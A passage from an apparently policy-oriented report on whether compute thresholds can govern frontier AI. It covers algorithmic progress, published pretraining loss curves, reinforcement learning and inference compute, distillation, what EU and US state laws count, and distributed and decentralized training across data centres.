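But Patel and Han suspect that better data matter more for small models than for large ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a very large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Good public data may therefore mostly help developers of small models, who gain least from new architectures. Patel and Han also argue that counting saved FLOP undervalues model research, because much of that research is what lets developers use large amounts of compute, for example by stopping long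 training runs from breaking down.

Their article gives another reason to be careful with the compute totals of released models. Developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as would minimize loss for their training compute, because this gives them a smaller model that is cheaper to run, both for customers and during reinforcement learning. A developer who didn't need to serve a model to millions of people could presumably reach the same capability with less training compute than the released models took.

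### Would limits on compute stop the research?

If small experiments are a poor guide to large runs, a limit on compute might also slow the discovery of better methods. In a 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett tried to find out how much. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation and hardware used to develop each one. He then asked which ones researchers could still have developed under a strict compute cap.

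About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the same was true of a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among the innovations that took significant resources, the amount required had been doubling each year, so a fixed cap might stop a larger share of future work.

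Half of the innovations may not account for half of the gain, because a count gives a major change the same weight as a minor adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress they could explain to a single change. Researchers under a cap might also develop a method whose benefit appears only in large runs, then abandon it because they could not see that benefit. Still, the result shows that restricting large training runs would not by itself stop the compute needed for a capability from falling.

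AI systems may weaken such a cap further. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Such models seem suited to improving training data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past data improvements were the kind that automated researchers could test simply by training models on different text and comparing the results.

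### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed evidence of how fast its pretraining is improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that companies will use loss in shared safety standards.

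The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On Raschka's definition, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

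In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

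The rise in effective compute behind a given fall in loss depends on α and E in the scaling law, so loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. With an illustrative α of 0.1, a fall from 0.90 to 0.78, about the size of the 2026 change, requires about four times the effective compute if training could in principle remove all of the loss (E = 0). If the irreducible loss is 0.5, the same fall requires about 35 times the effective compute. The public doesn't know the values of α and E for OpenAI's models and code.

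Effective compute also combines efficiency with raw compute, and OpenAI published only the loss. Raschka wants the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would largely separate the two. Without it, the record is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's effective compute grew much faster in 2026 than before. Under a scaling law, steady growth in effective compute makes the loss fall ever more slowly, so ordinary progress would have flattened the line instead of steepening it.

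The bend in METR's line could have occurred without any change in the pace of research. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, with a large stock of computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition, and METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

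OpenAI's earlier figures support gw's account. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A fall of 0.022 a year from late 2022 to early 2026 totals about 0.07, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. So nearly all of the progress in the slow period came at its start. Much of the sevenfold ratio reflects a period of unusually little progress at one company.

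Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different test data, so their values can't be compared directly. If a general leap in algorithms fully explained the faster fall at OpenAI, one might expect a sharper bend in Anthropic's curve too.

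Measurement problems could account for part of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made the slow period look slower than it was. It would not explain the steep fall two years later. OpenAI also admits that it used little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

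Ord also objected that OpenAI had measured loss on code, and recent models are trained on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters, using 19 models with public parameters. Their losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and his estimates of progress hardly changed with the type of text. These results weaken the objection, though OpenAI's models could differ from the ones he tested.

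Broader measures of capability have not jumped as well, which is harder to explain. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason step by step, and that improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this skill before 2026 and more through pretraining since. If so, the capability achievable with a given amount of compute has been rising more steadily than one would infer from the loss record.

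Results over the next year should help show whether gw's explanation is right or the acceleration will last. A company can use up a backlog of research and idle chips only once, so if gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the steep decline could continue. Pachocki thinks "an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

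## How much capability comes from outside the main training run?

OpenAI and Anthropic measured the loss of models that had only been through pretraining. As Kaplan notes, that measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Developers can also raise capability by fine-tuning a model on special material, connecting it to tools or training it on a stronger model's answers, and users can raise it by giving the model more computation for each question. The laws count only some of the computation used in these methods, so a regulator can learn less from a model's training total as more capability comes from the computation they leave out.

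### Reinforcement learning

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, describes the process in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two of its models. At each step, the model receives 1,568 tasks, many of them in programming, and attempts each one 16 times. Automatic tests check the results, and an AI grader compares attempts at the same task to pick out the better solutions. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make those solutions more likely. Over this stage, the larger model improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and the smaller one from 48.7 to 65.7.

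Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million. To compare that with pretraining, it helps to convert both into FLOP. The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If an hour on an H100 costs $2, an assumed price, then $2.6 million buys 1.3 million chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. That gives

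(1.3 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 2 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 FLOP

or 3% to 12% of the pretraining compute. In money the share is larger. At the same price, pretraining would have cost $12 million to $28 million, so reinforcement learning cost between 9% and 21% as much.

The two shares differ because chips are less efficient when they generate text. Xiaomi spent about 44% of the reinforcement learning budget on generating attempts, another 44% on adjusting the parameters, and the rest on the grader. Yet adjusting the parameters takes roughly three times as many operations per token as generating text. An official who looks only at FLOP will therefore underestimate how much hardware this stage occupies.

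Developers vary widely in how much compute they use for post-training. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. By contrast, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had been used to pretrain the base model. The post claims that leading laboratories in general have done the same, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that. Anthropic's totals below 10^26 FLOP already include post-training.

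The best share of training compute to use for reinforcement learning may grow as developers use more compute overall. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Such tests are too expensive on frontier models, so they pretrained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. When compute was scarce, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As compute increased, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, in one model from 5% to 32%. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If frontier models behave similarly, reinforcement learning will take up more of the total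 compute but will still depend on a strong pretrained model.

For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning made the first attempt much more likely to succeed but barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who could check the answers would have done nearly as well by asking the model from before reinforcement learning 16 times. Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning can therefore also come from more computation when the model is used.

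The philosopher Toby Ord thinks developers will have to rely increasingly on inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to show that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such increases at first because they started from very little, but he expects further ones to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that reasoning training probably brings more capability per unit of compute than other kinds of training do. Both can be right if the returns to reasoning training start high and then fall quickly.

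### Inference-time compute

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to spend more compute on a question. In parallel scaling, the model answers many times, and a vote or a checking program selects one answer. In sequential scaling, the model improves an answer step by step. In internal scaling, the model itself adjusts how long it reasons based on the difficulty of the question. A team of agents can combine all three, with several copies of a model working at once and each taking many steps.

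*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a model using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute typically matches the performance of one trained with about 100 times as much compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

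In one example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP to generate one token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. With 1,000 times as much inference compute, the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Normal inference compute grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so the larger model normally uses about ten times as much as the smaller one.

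| | Smaller model, normal use | Smaller model, heavy inference | Larger model, normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute per answer | 10^14 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP |
| Performance | Lower | About equal to the larger model | Higher |

The smaller model saves 99% of the training compute, but it takes 100 times as much inference compute to produce an answer of the same quality. After about a billion answers, the extra inference compute equals the training compute saved. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts commercial use at billions of queries a day, so a popular service would lose the saving within a day. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that this expense may make heavy inference unattractive to developers.

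The compute needed for inference matters much less to someone who has only a few difficult questions. Ten thousand answers from the smaller model would take 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what it took to train. The compute requirement therefore discourages mass use of a small model at high capability but does little to prevent occasional use, and a serious misuse might need only a few good answers.

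These exchange rates are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, and the underlying analysis dates from 2023, before developers released reasoning models. Much of the evidence also comes from repeated sampling on problems where a program can check whether an answer is right. Without such a check, a thousand attempts may include a correct answer that nobody can identify.

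*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the same model gets with a larger token budget, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, budgets were between 10 and 1,000 times the usual ones. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models. Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, mathematics and expert knowledge, and newer models generally reached higher scores when given a large budget.

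Extra inference compute improved hacking ability especially strongly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this ability by the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, this time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models. AISI had estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the gain from using 20 times more tokens equalled about 13 months of progress.

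The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model needs for it. In AISI's data, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. An evaluator who stops the model early will therefore miss its ability on the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

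Extra compute did not help on HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that the gains from extra compute are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack. In the hacking tests, the evaluators also told the models whether each attempt had succeeded. This may be somewhat realistic, since a hacker can often tell whether a break-in worked.

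In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes most of the recent improvement to models using more computation per answer. But this effect is hard to separate from training, because developers can train the next model on the best long answers, and that model may then reach the same answers with less reasoning. AISI found that newer models solved some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones. When developers train on long answers, the inference that produced them becomes an input to training, though a regulator might regard it as ordinary use.

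### Fine-tuning and tools

Fine-tuning a finished model often takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos note that Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, so a regulator could not examine every one. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1%, so they treat a fall of 2% as the smallest reliable improvement. This requires

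0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they round up. But loss measures general ability, and fine-tuning often improves a single skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved results on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. If the skill is a dangerous one, a 15% rule would miss it.

Tools can raise capability without changing a model's parameters. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) measured the benefit of letting a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, look up relevant passages while it answered a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The improvement was equivalent to training with about 3.6 times as much compute, or at least 11 times as much when the model also answered each question repeatedly. The passages probably overlapped with the model's training data, so some of the benefit may have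 come from having familiar information at hand.

An agent's capability also depends on the software around the model, which lets it run programs, keep notes and return to a task after a failure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that such software can turn a model of modest ability into a powerful agent, and that the capability lies in the software as much as in the model. A company can improve this software without training anything, so the agent becomes more capable while the model's compute total stays the same.

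### Distillation

In the most common form of distillation for language models, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. Learning from worked solutions takes much less compute than discovering them. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models. Xiaomi, for example, used MiMo-V2.6 to train a student with nine billion parameters and published the student for other researchers to use.

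Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. That looks high for distillation, because part of their evidence is that student models are often about a tenth the size of their teachers, and a smaller student is usually weaker. In one of their comparisons at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

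Sometimes distillation doesn't save compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models fine-tuned in the ordinary way to follow instructions with students trained to reason at length. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student to reach similar accuracy. The reasoning students also wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long, which made them more expensive to use. They compared better with the ordinary models on open-ended problems that required reasoning.

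Even if distillation saves only a modest amount of compute, it is a problem for a compute threshold, because the student model's total doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. If Nesov is right that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from Mythos, some of Opus's ability comes from a training run that he estimates was perhaps four times as large as its own.

The meaning of a low compute total therefore depends on how the developer achieved it. Distillation could let a developer succeed with little compute only after someone had completed a larger training run, while better methods could let it reach a new capability with little compute even when no stronger model exists to copy.

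### What the laws count

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be interpreted quite broadly to cover reasoning models. The European Commission's guidelines, published six months later, count reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation towards cumulative training compute, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer users.

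| Source of capability | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, including discarded examples, unless the data are publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Later modifications by the developer | Counted; the developer must keep tracking them | Counted if "material" |
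| Training of the teacher in distillation | Not counted | Not addressed |
| Tools and agent software | Not counted | Not counted |
| Ordinary use by customers | Not counted | Not counted |

The state laws count reinforcement learning but don't say whether the total includes the compute for generating and grading attempts, which took more than half of Xiaomi's compute budget for that stage. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models for "sovereign AI", shows how one developer applied the European method. For each stage of reinforcement learning, the developer counted the 32 chips that ran the grading model as well as the chips that did the training. The larger model's total was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

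*Thomson* also shows how uncertain such a count can be. The developer estimated that the chips ran at 35% of peak speed, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, in the first stage of reinforcement learning. That uncertainty is almost half the estimate, while the Commission wants the total to be accurate to within 30%. A developer that knows exactly how many chips it used can still struggle to meet that standard if reinforcement learning makes up much of the total.

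Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that governments also count inference compute when it goes far above the normal level, by converting it into the training compute it replaces. This would be hard to apply because the amount of inference compute often depends on the user and can change from one question to the next. The same model could exceed the threshold on a long programming task but stay below it when translating a letter. Its developer could not know the highest level in advance.

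The four laws attach some duties to use, such as reporting serious incidents, but no amount of inference brings a model above the threshold in any of them. If a model below the threshold became dangerous through heavy use, only the European Commission could respond, by designating it.

### Does heavy inference leave its own trace?

This gap might matter little if governments looked for data centres instead, because inference runs on the same chips as training. Inference already accounts for much of the industry's computing. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and a figure of 65% for a Meta language model in 2022. The reporting rule for computing clusters in the revoked American executive order would have covered the largest sites. Caputo notes that it applied above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is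 about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

This reply works for services with many users, but not for a small number of difficult tasks. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. AISI's budget of 50 million tokens then takes at most

2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 10^19 FLOP

which is one ten-millionth of the American threshold. At a tenth of its peak speed, a single H100 could perform that many operations in 28 hours, although a model of this size would need several chips to hold it. Even 10,000 such attempts would occupy 1,000 H100s for only about 12 days. So the size of a data centre says a good deal about how many people use a model and very little about whether one of them is using it for something dangerous.

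Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for governance depend on whether companies spend the additional inference compute on serving customers or on a more complex training process. He expects less need for power-intensive data centres if the compute serves customers, presumably because separate requests can run in separate places. Inference used for training takes place inside the laboratory as part of building a model. Reinforcement learning is the clearest example, and Xiaomi used thousands of chips at once for it. This kind of inference leaves detectable evidence, and the laws count at least part of it.

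An inspector would also have to distinguish training from inference. Monitoring tools can currently do this by looking at patterns of computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it may become harder as the two grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, since the chips alternate between generating answers and training the model on them.

Governments could instead supervise use directly. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them. Cloud providers, for instance, could check who their customers are and keep records. These checks are easier for training, where a few large customers book chips for months, than for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy.

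Ansari rated none of the 20 methods adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards built into a model, though it leaves a cloud provider's controls in place. If the developer has published the model's parameters, people can run it on their own hardware, where no provider can apply those controls.

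## Can a frontier model be trained without one large data centre?

Unlike self-reporting, outside observation relies on frontier training happening in a few very large buildings. That was a safe assumption when governments chose their thresholds. Researchers have since trained single models across several sites, some of them joined only by ordinary internet connections. How far distributed training can go depends mostly on who owns the sites.

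### Why the chips normally sit together

When a developer trains a large model, many groups of chips each work on a copy of it. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then average their results and make the same change to every copy before starting the next batch. As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) explain in *DiLoCo*, a developer therefore has to power thousands of chips in one place and join them with very fast cables, and a single failed chip can halt the whole run.

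The data in each exchange are about as large as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model like the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and a home connection that sends 60 million bits a second. At 32 bits per parameter, sending one set of changes and receiving the average takes

(2 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 32) / (6 × 10^7) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds, or 8.3 days

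Training such a model takes about 235,000 exchanges, so the communication alone would last more than 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo cuts the traffic

Douillard and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, let the sites communicate much less often. Their method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, works in rounds:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
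2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, typically several hundred.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences.
4. An "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which worked better than simply averaging the copies.
5. The sites receive the updated model and begin the next round.

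If θ stands for the shared parameters and θ_i for those of site i after its H steps, then with k sites

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θ_i)

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

With H = 500, the DeepSeek example needs 235,000 / 500 = 470 exchanges. Over a home connection, each exchange takes 8.3 days, so all of them take about 11 years instead of 5,000, which is still too slow to be useful. At one billion bits a second, and with 4 bits per parameter instead of 32, they would take about a month in total.

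In the main experiment, eight workers trained a very small model, with 150 million parameters. The researchers measured perplexity, another way of expressing loss, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training that ran at a similar speed and used the same compute and data but communicated at every step. Using the same compute to make eight times as many small updates, one after another, gave a better result of 14.72 but took eight times as long.

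DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the sites still exchange the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard et al., 2025) divides the parameters into fragments, which the sites exchange one at a time on a staggered schedule. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late. When the sites also exchange the data as 4-bit numbers, this method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training, according to Epoch AI.

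The sites still had to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Each site sends its fragments to a central program, which updates the shared model as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent theirs. The program waits briefly for slower sites if there is time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails can rejoin later.

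The researchers tested this by simulating hardware failures. With 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, a failure would occur about every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled groups of chips still spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue. Benchmark scores were about the same. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run, and with extra chips that joined only when they were free. In one test, adding up to three times as much capacity for part of the run cut training time by 38%.

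Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, according to Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), a company blog post. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get from existing connections. The training ran more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation.

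These tests were small by frontier standards. The largest in the paper to which the formula C ≈ 6ND can be applied used a model with 5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. That works out to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/300 of the European threshold.

### Companies that link their own data centres

A large company can avoid most of these complications by laying its own cable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than any power plant in the United States can supply. The plan places data centres next to 23 existing gas plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 km of optical fibre.

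The sites would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 500 times the American threshold. Epoch AI assumed conventional training, with an exchange after every batch, on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million batches in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites would have to complete each exchange in under a quarter of a second.

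Distance is a minor problem, because a signal crosses 4,800 km of fibre in 24 milliseconds. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so each link would need to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. With links that fast, an exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, most of it spent sending the data, and the whole run would last at most five days longer than at one site.

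The fibre network would cost about $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the computing equipment another $150 billion, so the network would be well under 1% of the total cost.

Companies still have good reasons to prefer a single campus. Long links can fail, software for several sites is harder to write, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A future training method might also need more communication between sites than the links could carry. Epoch AI expected companies to secure the largest sites they could, and to link several mainly for runs of more than 10 gigawatts. It also noted, in favour of linking, that utilities are reluctant to build for one enormous customer, and that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months.

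Companies have already begun training models across more than one data centre. Google trained its first Gemini model across several, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though how far apart they were is unclear. An industry analyst quoted in the same article says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion for fibre to connect its sites. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

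The sites in Epoch AI's plan would be conspicuous. Even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips. But the legal thresholds are far below the scale of that plan. On the same assumptions about the chips, training with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days requires only about 7,400 chips and 20 megawatts, which a company could divide among ten ordinary sites. Linking sites therefore matters more for runs near the thresholds than for the largest runs, whose individual sites would still be huge.

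### Groups that pool hardware over the internet

Decentralized training, where the sites belong to different owners, is harder. The participants usually have slow connections and different equipment, they may leave at any time, and some may cheat.

The start-up Prime Intellect produced the first well-known model of this kind, INTELLECT-1, in 2024. It used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and up to 14 participants, each with eight H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score about 98 on its capability index, on which GPT-4 scored 125.8. INTELLECT-1's estimated score is similar to that of a small Chinese model trained with about as much compute at around the same time.

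The largest completed run appears to be Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking permission, and at least 70 participants did. On average, 17 contributed to each round, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so about 135 chips were doing useful work at a time. With 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, the training compute was

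6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. To keep the exchange that short, each sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model, at 2 bits each, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This reduced the amount of data sent more than 146-fold.

A blockchain-based system selected contributions by testing whether each one lowered the model's loss on a sample of text. To catch participants who copied from others, it also compared how much each contribution improved the model on the text assigned to that participant and on other text.

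The table compares the decentralized runs with models trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so random guessing gets about 25%. The compute figures are calculated from C ≈ 6ND, and the scores come from Lidin and colleagues.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralized | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
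| Consilience (first run) | Decentralized | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralized | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 41.7% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

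Consilience, from Nous Research, did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B slightly outscored both centrally trained models of its size on this exam, but scored lower than them on some other tests, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for K2.

The result shows that decentralized training can produce a respectable model. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training text and methods have improved since, so matching it in 2026 is less of an achievement than the scores suggest. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but may find a bit old-fashioned now.

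Several projects have announced models with more parameters than Covenant-72B. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the training of a 100-billion-parameter model as the largest such run over the open internet. But Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. The run used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Another company, 0G, advertises a training framework for 107 billion parameters, which it describes as a general framework and not a single model. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported plans to train a much larger model on the network that had hosted Covenant-72B.

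A modest conventional cluster can supply much more compute. In August 2026, the open research project Marin began training a model that uses 23 billion parameters per token, and it planned to train on 18 trillion tokens over about three months (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Huxiu's Chinese news report *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the hardware at 11 Nvidia racks holding 792 chips and the total compute at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That total is over five times the compute of Covenant-72B but still below the European threshold.

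### What decentralized training loses

Training across sites loses some quality because the sites average their models infrequently. Their copies drift apart while they train alone, so averaging them is less accurate than averaging after every batch. In the original DiLoCo experiments, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. The Covenant team was able to use a short interval of 30 steps because it compressed the data so heavily.

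Adding more copies costs more. Douillard and colleagues found that going from 8 workers to 64, with eight times as much total compute, lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Zachary Charles and colleagues studied the effect across model sizes in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). By Epoch AI's reading of their results, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, a run with 10,000 copies needs

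1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) ≈ 6

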